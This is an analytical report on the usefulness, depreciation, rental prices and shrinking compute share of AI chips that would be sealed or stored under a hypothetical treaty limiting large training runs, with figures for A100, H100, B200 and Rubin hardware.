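The largest hidden loss for older chips comes from the number formats they support. Epoch AI believes the major AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers. In 8-bit training, a B200 has 14 times the peak speed of an A100, which still has to use 16-bit numbers, and Rubin has 56 times. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, the B200 is only 7 times as fast. Actual gains are smaller because a chip also spends time moving data. Nvidia claims that the H100 trains GPT-3, a 2020 language model, up to four times as fast as the A100, although its 8-bit speed is more than six times the A100's 16-bit speed. That claim is Nvidia's own projection, as is its newer claim that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train certain models.

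The number format used in training also affects how inspectors should count a mixed stockpile. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, in either floating-point or whole-number arithmetic. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit whole-number operations per second, which makes it worth 0.32 of an H100. But training normally uses floating-point numbers, because whole-number formats handle the very large and very small values in gradients badly. If the H100 trains in 8-bit numbers and the A100 in 16-bit ones, the A100 is worth about 0.16 of an H100. A treaty that used Epoch AI's conversion would then overstate the training capacity of a stock of A100s by a factor of two.

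Older chips fall further behind on very large models because of their memory and links. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB before counting any working space. One Rubin rack holds 20.7 TB, and all 72 of its GPUs exchange data over fast direct links. The same model needs at least 200 A100s with 80 GB each, spread over 25 eight-GPU servers, or twice as many of the 40 GB version. Traffic between servers uses the ordinary network, which is far slower. Even in a modern B200 server, the direct links carry 14.4 TB per second in total, 18 times the network connection's 0.8 TB. Engineers can arrange the work so that less data crosses the network, but this takes skill and usually slows the cluster somewhat.

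The penalty for using old chips looks even larger when running finished models. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that the largest models have outgrown the eight-GPU groups of the H100 generation, though Nvidia sells the larger groups that would replace them. Epoch AI has found something similar. By its index, which counts memory and links as well as speed, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Running models matters to a breakout too, because developers now often finish a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. An old stockpile would probably lag further behind new chips at this stage than in initial training.

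### Where old chips hold up

The 320,500 older A100s have 25.6 million GB of memory, about three times as much as the 44,400 newer B200s, and their total memory bandwidth is nearly twice as high. The direct links between GPUs also have more than twice the combined capacity in the A100 cluster. Chip designers have increased calculating speed faster than memory bandwidth, so a new GPU is more likely to wait for data. An A100 may therefore reach a higher share of its peak speed on jobs that read a lot of memory for each calculation, if those jobs divide neatly among many small servers.

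Old systems are also easier to house. An A100 server draws just under 6 kW if its overheads are proportionally the same as a B200 server's. Fans can remove that much heat, and a rack with one or two such servers would fit in many ordinary data halls. The B200 also comes in air-cooled servers, but they draw more than twice as much power. A GB200 rack needs 120 kW or more, as much as about 20 A100 servers, and cannot work without liquid cooling. Its 36 modules alone draw 97 kW. Nvidia cools the compute trays of its Rubin racks entirely with liquid.

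This makes A100s easier to disperse. With 5,000 A100s, a site of the size Scher and Thiergart suggested for distributed training would draw about 4 MW, which many existing buildings could supply. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s would take 64 of these sites. Spreading the chips out this way would make their power use less visible, but the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which is a difficult networking problem. Ten sites might be enough for a government that wanted to train a smaller model.

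Few of the chips stored under a future agreement would be A100s, because Nvidia's sales had moved mostly to Blackwell by 2025, largely in 72-GPU racks. In storage, those racks would keep the 8-bit arithmetic, large memories and fast links that A100s lack. But if inspectors moved them to a plain warehouse, the owner would need a hall with heavy power cables and liquid cooling before it could use them again. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A hall for 40,000 GB200 GPUs would need only about a tenth of that power and might take less time to build. If the original hall stayed intact, the owner would not have to build anything.

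## The dispute over how many years to depreciate AI chips

Companies that own AI chips estimate how many years the chips will be worth running and record that number in their accounts. Most large technology companies now use five or six years, but since late 2025 some investors have argued that the true figure is two or three. These figures don't measure when a chip will fail, and anyone who reads them that way will misjudge what a stockpile can do.

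### How depreciation spreads a cost

A company that buys a machine records the price as an expense spread over the machine's useful life, in yearly charges called depreciation. Large cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. Under this method, the depreciation on $10 billion of servers is $3.3 billion a year over three years or $1.7 billion a year over six. A company that chooses six years reports $1.7 billion more profit before tax in the first year than if it had chosen three, although it paid the same price.

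The extra profit comes from delaying the expense. After three years the first company has nothing left to charge, while the second still has $5 billion to go. The effect is larger for a company that buys another $10 billion of servers every year:

| Year | Charge with three-year lives | Charge with six-year lives | Extra profit from the longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
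| 2 | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $8.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 6 | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |

From the sixth year on, the choice of depreciation period affects profit only if purchases keep growing, and they have been growing fast. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reported spending $116 billion on property and equipment, up from $65 billion a year earlier. Its charge for depreciation, amortization and similar items rose much less, from $29 billion to $39 billion.

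A company depreciates only the part of a machine's cost that it does not expect to recover by reselling the machine. If it buys $10 billion of servers and plans to sell them after three years for $4 billion, it charges $2 billion a year. A company that runs the same servers for six years and then scraps them charges about $1.7 billion a year. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) uses this point to argue that the differences between companies' schedules are smaller than they look.

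Second, a company that changes its estimate of how long servers last applies the new life only to the cost it has not yet charged. Suppose the servers are halfway through a four-year life, with $5 billion left on the books. The company would charge $2.5 billion in each of the next two years. If it extends the life to six years, it instead charges $1.25 billion in each of the next four, which immediately raises its profit on machines it already owns.

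### Which companies changed their schedules

Between 2022 and 2024 the big cloud companies lengthened the lives of their servers. In January 2025, Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions.

| Company | Takes effect | Equipment | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers | 4 years | 5 years |
| Microsoft | 2022 | Servers and network equipment | 4 years | 6 years |
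| Alphabet | 2023 | Servers | 4 years | 6 years |
| Oracle | 2023 | Servers | 4 years | 5 years |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 years | 6 years |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network equipment | 4 to 5 years | 5.5 years |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment | 6 years | 5 years |

The Microsoft and Oracle entries come from The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), and the Amazon entries come from company filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

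The changes added billions of dollars to net income, about 4 per cent of each company's total for the year. Alphabet (2024), Google's parent company, reported that its change cut depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023 and added $3.0 billion to net income. Meta (2025) expected its change to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion in the first year. It reported a $2.59 billion gain in net income in its next annual report, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

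Amazon attributed its cut to the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. The shorter life added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025. The extra quarterly charge grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third, as Amazon bought more of the affected equipment. It had also decided in late 2024 to retire some servers early, which cost about $920 million that quarter and, by the company's forecast, another $0.6 billion in 2025, according to the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon also attributed the early retirements to the pace of technology development, and did not say the machines were breaking.

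Meta and Amazon may both have been right about their own equipment. Amazon rents its servers to customers who can go elsewhere for a newer chip, while Meta uses its servers for its own products and can move an old one to easier work.

In July 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, announced another change, which extended the useful lives of data centre and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). In September 2026 Cooper still described five or six years as the usual life for servers.

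None of these schedules is specific to AI chips. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes about company accounts, argues in *Depreciation of GPUs* (2025) that the extensions of 2022 to 2024 covered servers as a class, in data centres that mostly held ordinary processors. The companies later applied the same depreciation period to a fleet with many more GPUs. She thinks the fair complaint is that they did not review it when the mix changed. Cooper mainly objects to the American rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. International rules do, so an airline may depreciate an airframe over a different period from other parts of the aircraft. He thinks separate schedules for the parts of AI infrastructure would probably raise charges in the early years.

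### Burry's estimate

In posts on X in November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 collapse of the American housing market, accused the big technology companies of understating depreciation, which he called a common kind of fraud. He argued that Nvidia brings out new chips so quickly that the real economic life of an AI server is two to three years. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimates that this would overstate profits by 26.9 per cent at Oracle and 20.8 per cent at Meta.

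Burry's total averages about $59 billion a year. Two months earlier, *The Economist* had calculated that three-year lives would lower the combined pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion a year, or about 8 per cent, and that two-year lives would double the reduction. Burry's estimate covers later years, when the companies will have far more equipment on their books, which probably explains much of the difference.

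The $176 billion is depreciation expense that, in Burry's view, the companies would report too late. They have already spent the money or will spend it under either schedule. Shareholders would suffer if the companies had to replace their servers after three years while still depreciating the old ones.

An accusation of fraud is hard to support, because under American accounting rules a useful life is an estimate, and auditors must approve any change to it. Usvyatsky explains that a bad estimate becomes an error only if it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or if the company broke the rules in making it. She still expects companies that depreciate GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten that period.

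Burry was betting about $1 billion against the AI boom, so he would gain if AI shares fell. So would Jim Morrow of the investment firm Callodine Capital, who told Roytburg that Burry was "spot on" and who held no long positions in technology shares. Their numbers may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to check them.

Morrow's explanation is more useful for judging stored chips than Burry's total. He compares an old GPU to a 2018 laptop struggling with the latest video-editing program, and he accepts that old chips keep working while losing their economic value. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, gives an even shorter economic life of one or two years. Jarc also claims that the newest GPUs wear out faster than depreciation schedules allow, but he mostly argues from Nvidia's yearly releases and from AI companies selling computing below cost, which he thinks keeps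 demand for old chips artificially high. Apart from the claim about wear, the critics are describing obsolescence.

### The replies

Nvidia responded in a memo to Wall Street analysts, arguing that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that matches how long they have seen the chips last and stay busy. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes the memo, relying on CNBC's report of it. The argument is partly circular, since Burry disputes those same customers' schedules. The customers have records of how their chips perform but have published little of them.

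Nvidia benefits when buyers expect its GPUs to last, because they would pay less for one they expected to work for only two years. But Nvidia also gains when owners replace chips that still work. In March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell chips were widely available "you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers*. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100.

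The cloud companies benefit from long schedules too, at least for a few years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Cooper thinks the companies have a reason not to exaggerate, because a company that picks too long a life must later raise its depreciation charges or report a loss when it scraps the equipment, and then explain this to investors. Amazon's $920 million charge was a loss of this kind. But this may not restrain companies much, since they often leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer to discuss.

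The record of past chips favours the longer estimates. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) found that Google's and Microsoft's clouds withdrew three older Nvidia models, the K80, P100 and V100, after about seven to nine years, none because the chips had stopped working. Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from its programming software after eight years. But these models predate the AI boom, and Zeoli thinks a GPU earns most of its money early in its life, so straight-line depreciation can overstate profits even if the chip runs for six years or more.

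Another defence of long schedules compares what an old chip costs to run with what it can earn. An H100 in a data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so at $80 per megawatt-hour its electricity costs 11 cents an hour. Buying the chip costs far more. At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 per H100 and a 10 per cent return, an owner would need about $1.06 for every hour of the first year to recover the cost in six years, or $1.66 to recover it in three.

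| What the income has to cover | Income needed per hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.11 |
| Electricity, purchase over six years and a 10 per cent return | $1.06 |
| Electricity, purchase over three years and a 10 per cent return | $1.66 |

An owner who can rent out a chip for only 50 cents an hour has made a poor investment but would lose more by switching it off. Counting staff, space and repairs would raise the lowest rent at which the chip is worth running, though probably not to anywhere near a dollar an hour. Actual rents determine how many years a chip remains worth running despite having been a bad purchase.

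Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests of obsolescence. Brightman, a critic of the five- and six-year schedules, considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). A chip could fail this test after three years and still earn enough to cover its electricity after eight. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) argues that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the spending will pay off.

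### What a useful life measures

Accountants describe depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", meaning that it divides a past cost between years. A chip's useful life is the period over which a particular owner expects to benefit from it. This may differ from both its economic life and its physical life, according to a guide by the accounting firm PwC that Usvyatsky quotes. The same chip can therefore have a useful life of five years at Amazon and five and a half at Meta. A government holding it for one forbidden training run would have no reason to assign it a useful life.

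The accounts are even less informative when chips are not running. Morrow told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for a power connection loses a billion dollars a month to depreciation, which assumes a life of just under three years. But companies do not depreciate new equipment until they put it into service, so the accounts would include no charge for GPUs that nobody has installed. The loss is real, because the owner misses the months in which the chips would earn most, but when the power arrives the chips will be exactly as fast as on the day they were delivered.

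If an agreement forced a company to seal chips that were already in use, its accounts would probably err in the other direction. The company could no longer expect to earn anything from the chips, so it might write off most of their remaining cost at once, leaving them with almost no book value even though they still worked.

In the table, an owner buys 100,000 H100s for $3.1 billion and stores them at once, but keeps depreciating them. The last column shows how long the chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, at half their peak 16-bit speed, if 1 per cent failed each year.

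| Years in storage | Book value, three-year life | Book value, six-year life | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion | 23.4 days |
| 3 | Zero | $1.6 billion | 24.1 days |
| 6 | Zero | Zero | 24.9 days |

After three years, the chips are worth nothing under one schedule and half their price under the other, but the training time is the same because the useful life does not change N, P, u or s in the breakout formula. The small delay in the table comes entirely from failed chips. Even if Burry is right about commercial lives, inspectors would have no reason to guard a four-year-old stockpile less closely than a new one.

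Depreciation schedules offer some indirect evidence about physical life. A company is unlikely to plan on six years of use, or to persuade its auditors to accept the plan, if most of its chips fail within two. Zeoli's count of six GPUs physically replaced out of 1,056 on the Delta computer is consistent with this. The evidence from schedules is weak, because the six years cover whole servers, which owners can repair, and because no schedule covers chips in storage.

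Depreciation schedules also help predict when companies will sell or discard old chips. A company that depreciates its servers over five years can replace a five-year-old server without taking a loss, so many chips may come up for sale or disposal around that age, and inspectors would need to follow them to their next owner. The schedules are only a rough guide, given how long the cloud companies kept their older GPUs.

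Book values could matter most in negotiations over compensation. If an agreement sealed servers bought two years earlier for $10 billion, a company that depreciates servers over six years would still have $6.7 billion on its books, while one that uses three years would have $3.3 billion. A government that paid owners the book value would pay the first company twice as much as the second for identical machines. Companies that expected an agreement might then choose longer depreciation periods.

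Company accounts are of little use for counting chips. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* explains that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation as a separate line in their income statements. A new American rule will make most companies report depreciation separately from 2028, but in dollars, with no count of chips by model or age. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data and his own assumptions, even though he had picked Meta because it has disclosed more about its chips than its rivals. Inspectors would instead have to rely on the draft treaty's declarations, which should include chips that owners have already written down to zero.

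## What rental prices say about older chips

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies. Both sides of the depreciation dispute appeal to these rents because the rent on a three-year-old chip depends on what customers will pay, while owners choose their own depreciation schedules. An H100's rent fell by about three quarters between 2023 and late 2025, then rose through much of 2026.

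### Training first, lesser work later

Nvidia points to the second-hand market when critics ask how a chip can last six years while the company keeps releasing faster ones. A chip starts out training the largest models. When newer chips take over that work, its owner moves it to inference, which far more businesses need, and later to scientific computing and other jobs where speed matters less. Supporters call this the "value cascade". If every step pays reasonably well, an owner can justify a six-year depreciation schedule for a chip that spent only a year or two training the largest models.

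Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, argues that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give old chips this second use. Ornn found that completing a task with the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much as with a comparable closed model. A customer who rents chips to run such a model would pay $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), assuming the chips never stand idle. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some interest in an active rental market.

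In *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, rejects the cascade. He accepts that old chips will find buyers but thinks prices will be too low to support a five- or six-year life. He sees too few buyers, because most companies rent AI services from the big clouds and have no use for a second-hand GPU. Buyers would also need power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and the companies that have those are largely the ones trying to sell.

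Kshirsagar also objects that each step of the cascade has to absorb the chips from the step above before the next generation arrives, every 12 to 18 months. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 per cent of their value a year.

He also argues that old chips waste scarce electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by running efficient chips, and an H100 becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn. He thought this point was near, citing rents that he said had fallen to running costs plus a small margin.

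### The H100's rent since 2023

No single official price exists. Most rentals are private contracts of six months or more, and the prices clouds advertise may differ from what customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives figures for one-year contracts from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and buyers. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the rise of an index published by the data company Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions with the median of 36 advertised rates. The September figure in the table is the least reliable because Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week* took it from an X user.

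| Date | Dollars per H100 per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the 2023 shortage | Over 8 | Rental rate cited by Kshirsagar |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contract |
| 17 December 2025 | 2.10 | Silicon Data |
| January 2026 | Just under 2 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contract |
| August 2026 | Nearly 3 | Silicon Data |
| Early September 2026 | 3.28 | Post on X |
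| Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | Transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | Advertised median |

The highest of the 2026 figures is less than half the 2023 peak. The lowest, $1.70, is a few cents above the $1.66 an hour needed to recover an H100's purchase price in three years, not counting the costs of staff, space and idle time. Amazon's prices kept rising into the autumn. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that the company raised its price for reserved blocks of H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the H100's rental price was still rising in the last week of November.

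Two news reports in October 2026 gave different figures for the rise in H100 rents since January. Asianet Newsable reported 35 per cent, and iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reported 54 per cent. Both were relaying the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had charted Ornn's prices. Sternstein (2026) published the original charts on 23 October in *Charts of the Week*, and they contain two separate comparisons. The first compares each chip's latest rent with its rent at the start of 2026, and rents had risen for every model, even the A100. The second compares the latest rent with straight-line depreciation over six years, and rents were 9 to 143 per cent above that line.

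iXBT gave rises of 9 per cent for the A100 and 143 per cent for the H200, an H100 with more memory. Those are exactly the ends of Sternstein's second range, so iXBT probably mistook the gap above the line for a rise since January. The better figure for the H100 from January to late October is therefore 35 per cent.

The mistake matters because a rent can be above the line and still have fallen a long way. The line puts a chip three years into a six-year life at half its starting rent, so a rent 54 per cent above the line is 77 per cent of the starting rent. Sternstein concedes that the A100 and H100 spent more time below the line than above it, and that prices only began rising sharply in April 2026. a16z's *Charts of the Week* from November 2025 showed rents for both chips falling that spring and summer.

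### How the Princeton objections fared

Kshirsagar was writing near the bottom of the market, and rental prices over the following year weakened his claim that there were too few buyers. Contract renewals give the clearest comparison because they show the old and new prices of the same chip. In late 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis saw H100 contracts renewed at the same rates as two or three years before. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

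The longest commitment is for A100s, which CoreWeave has rented out under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the model first appeared (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). One reason is that many A100s sit in halls that cannot cool the newest racks, so the owner's alternative may be an empty hall. CoreWeave's finance chief said that very little of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so these prices come from a small share of its chips.

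Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the same point as an owner of chips in an interview with John Collison on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, released on 12 October 2026. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes him as saying that the value of even an H100 was "higher than it was last year", because computing power was still scarce. He expected Meta to keep using its GPUs after writing them off completely. Zuckerberg was defending very large spending, and in the same interview, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*, he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before Meta knew whether its AI products would succeed. But rental prices support his claim about value. The October 2026 transaction price was about 60 per cent above the one-year contract price of October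 2025, although the two measures differ.

Prices of used chips also rose, at least up to March 2026. Barkr (2026), a firm that trades second-hand GPUs, calculates a price index that follows the same models over time. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026. It climbed in the first half of 2025 even though rents were falling, perhaps because it relies partly on advertised prices.

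The cascade has not worked quite as Nvidia describes it. SemiAnalysis found that the newest racks are the best choice for running many large models, but that an H100 can still give the best value for training. It also found that AI laboratories were renewing their H100 clusters instead of handing them down. Customers with a free choice were therefore paying to train on three-year-old chips, which is more useful evidence about a stockpile than any resale price.

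The evidence on new supply is less clear. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 100,128 GPUs in working Grace-Blackwell systems, which include the 72-GPU racks, on 1 July 2026. That was under 5 per cent of the 2.07 million that companies had installed, begun installing or announced, so most of the surge in supply Kshirsagar expected had not arrived. The count relies on public information and surely misses many chips. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace-Blackwell GPUs, which would account for the entire count.

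A flood of second-hand chips may still be coming. Kshirsagar compared the pool of second-hand buyers with Nvidia's data-centre sales of $115 billion a year. Nvidia sold almost as much, $107.6 billion, in just the three months to 25 October 2026. Most of those chips will need a second use around 2029 or later, and rental prices from 2026 can't show whether there will be enough buyers by then.

One of the two arguments in Kshirsagar's claim about electricity is that an old chip may cost more to power than it earns. This was far from true even in December 2025. At $80 per megawatt-hour, an H100 uses 11 cents of electricity an hour, and the price would have to reach about $1,500 per megawatt-hour for electricity alone to equal the chip's hourly rent of $2.10. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws 6.5 kW, according to Tom's Hardware, so each A100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour before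 cooling and rents for $1.35.

The other argument, that old chips take up power newer ones would use better, is stronger. A B200 needs about 2 kW, enough for 1.4 H100s. At Silicon Data's January prices of just under $5 an hour for a B200 and $2 for an H100, the B200 brought in about 75 per cent more from the same power. At the August prices of roughly $5.65 and $3, the advantage was about 30 per cent. In late November, EconoTimes reported an implied B200 price of $9.52. If H100s stayed near $3, a B200 at that price would bring in more than twice as much per kilowatt, and the extra income would pay for it in under a year.

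These are different indexes, and the gap between them is too wide for much confidence. Still, an owner short of power could profit from replacing H100s even while H100 rents are rising, if new chips are available. New chips were often unavailable in March 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

### What a fall in demand would do

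Rents began to weaken in late 2026, mostly for newer chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of that report, adds that an executive at one AI company saw multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 dropped 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell price by as much as 35 per cent.

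If demand fell further, rents could drop a long way before anyone switched off an H100, because its electricity costs so little. Supply would hardly shrink, so the fall in demand would lead almost entirely to lower prices. Long contracts would partly protect owners for a while, but only those whose customers could still pay. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customers cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

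An agreement might be easiest to reach when rents are low, because sealing chips would then cost less. Low rents would also put many chips on the market. Waters describes small cloud companies with heavy debts, and CoreWeave's bonds maturing in 2031 yield about 18 per cent. If such companies failed, their lenders would sell the GPUs to any buyer, and inspectors would have to track thousands of machines to new owners.

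### Scarcity, quality and sealed chips

A chip's rent depends on how good it is, how much computing power customers want and how much the market can supply. Supply depends on factories, memory and electricity. In the summer of 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 GW of power but only 1.5 GW connected, which left customers competing for the chips already running. iXBT suggests that better software also adds to demand, since cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. Kress reported that the price of AI output fell almost 60 per cent between May and November while usage and Hopper rents rose.

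Comparing an old chip's rent with a new one's removes some of the effect of scarcity. According to Asianet Newsable's figures, the H100's rent rose 35 per cent between January and October 2026 while the B200's rose 120 per cent, so the H100's rent fell almost 40 per cent relative to the B200's. By this measure, the H100 continued to become obsolete during the shortage. But in Silicon Data's prices, the H100's rent rose relative to the B200's between January and August, so the size and even the direction of the change remain uncertain.

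A separation regime would directly worsen the shortage and help to drive up rents, because sealing chips would deliberately keep supply off the market. SemiAnalysis describes a smaller version of this effect in early 2026, when memory costs pushed up server prices and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The resulting loss of supply helped to drive up rents.

The size of the effect depends on how much customers cut back when rents rise. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in rents reduces the chip-hours they want by about 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5. If inspectors sealed a tenth of all chips, rents would have to rise by a factor of 1 / 0.9², or about 23 per cent, to reduce demand to the remaining supply. The owners of the unsealed chips would together collect 11 per cent more than all owners had before, while the owners of the sealed chips would collect nothing. In principle,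 a levy on the first group could compensate the second.

The elasticity is an assumption, though SemiAnalysis describes demand as relatively insensitive to price for now. An agreement that banned large training runs would also remove some of the demand, and if it sealed only as many chips as those runs had been using, rents might not change. A halt to chip production would raise rents.

### The income lost in storage

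At $2.50 an hour, 100,000 H100s rented out all year would bring in 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50, or about $2.2 billion. Switching them off would save about $100 million in electricity, plus some staff and repair costs. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, the income would be $1.5 billion, and at $3.28 it would be $2.9 billion.

Buying the same chips would cost somewhat more than one year's rent. IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu prices* (2026) gives $25,000 to $31,000 for an H100 in August 2026, or $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion for 100,000. If the rent stayed at $2.50 an hour, storing the chips for three years would forgo $6.6 billion in rent, and storing them for seven would forgo $15.3 billion. The rent probably would not stay at that level for so long. If it fell by a fifth every year, the forgone rent would be $5.3 billion over three years and $8.7 billion over seven, and the seven-year figure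 is still about three times the purchase price.

The loss is also large compared with the cost of the runs the agreement forbids. Renting these chips for the 23 days that a 10^26 FLOP run takes would cost about $140 million, so a year of storage loses as much money as fifteen or sixteen such runs would cost.

Owners and their lenders would press for release or compensation. Waters reports that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave with GPUs as security. Sealing chips would raise rents, which would increase the bill for a government that paid owners the market rate. If inspectors sealed a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and all of those rented at H100 prices, compensation would cost about $44 billion a year at $2.50 an hour, and $54 billion after the 23 per cent rise in the example above.

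Supervised use, which the draft treaty prefers to sealing, would reduce the loss because chips that run approved models behind a slow connection still earn money. They might earn less than they do now. If SemiAnalysis is right that H100s give their best value in training, limiting them to inference would rule out the work customers pay for most readily. But inspectors would have to monitor working chips, which is harder than checking that a building has no power.

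High rents also reward small-scale cheating by people with no interest in building a forbidden model. One H100 taken from a sealed hall could earn about $22,000 a year in rent, most of its purchase price. Demand for chips already defeats some export controls. Waters mentions a Bloomberg report from November 2026 that Blackwell chips barred from China had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. If inspectors found a hundred chips missing, they would have to work out whether a thief had sold them for commercial use or a government had begun to assemble a cluster.

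## The shrinking share of stored chips in world computing power

As factories produce new chips, stored chips make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Their share can fall by more than 90% in three years, even though the chips work as well as before. Whether this makes them less dangerous depends on what a government would use them for and who controls the new chips.

### How quickly the world's stock grows

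Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It converted the sales of five chip designers into H100-equivalents and fitted an exponential trend to the quarterly totals.

If the world's stock of computing power grows by a factor of g every year, a fixed stock that starts as a fraction f of the total makes up f / g^t of it after t years. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a fixed stock that began as all of the world's computing power would be about 30 per cent of it after one year, 9 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. One that began as a tenth of the total would be 0.3 per cent after three years. Chip failures barely change the result. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because at this pace the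 last two years' shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

The figure of 3.3 is for sales, though. The stock grows at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for some years, and they have not. In a newer analysis, published in *Data Insights* in October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. They had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales of the H100 took off, and the longer trend includes that surge. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July.

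Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. This implies that buyers acquired about 13 million in 2025. The table uses these figures and assumes that an agreement sealed all 20 million at the end of that year.

| What happens to sales | Sealed share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 7 years |
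|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Yearly sales grow 2.5 times a year | 38% | 15% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Yearly sales stay at the 2025 level | 60% | 43% | 33% | 18% |
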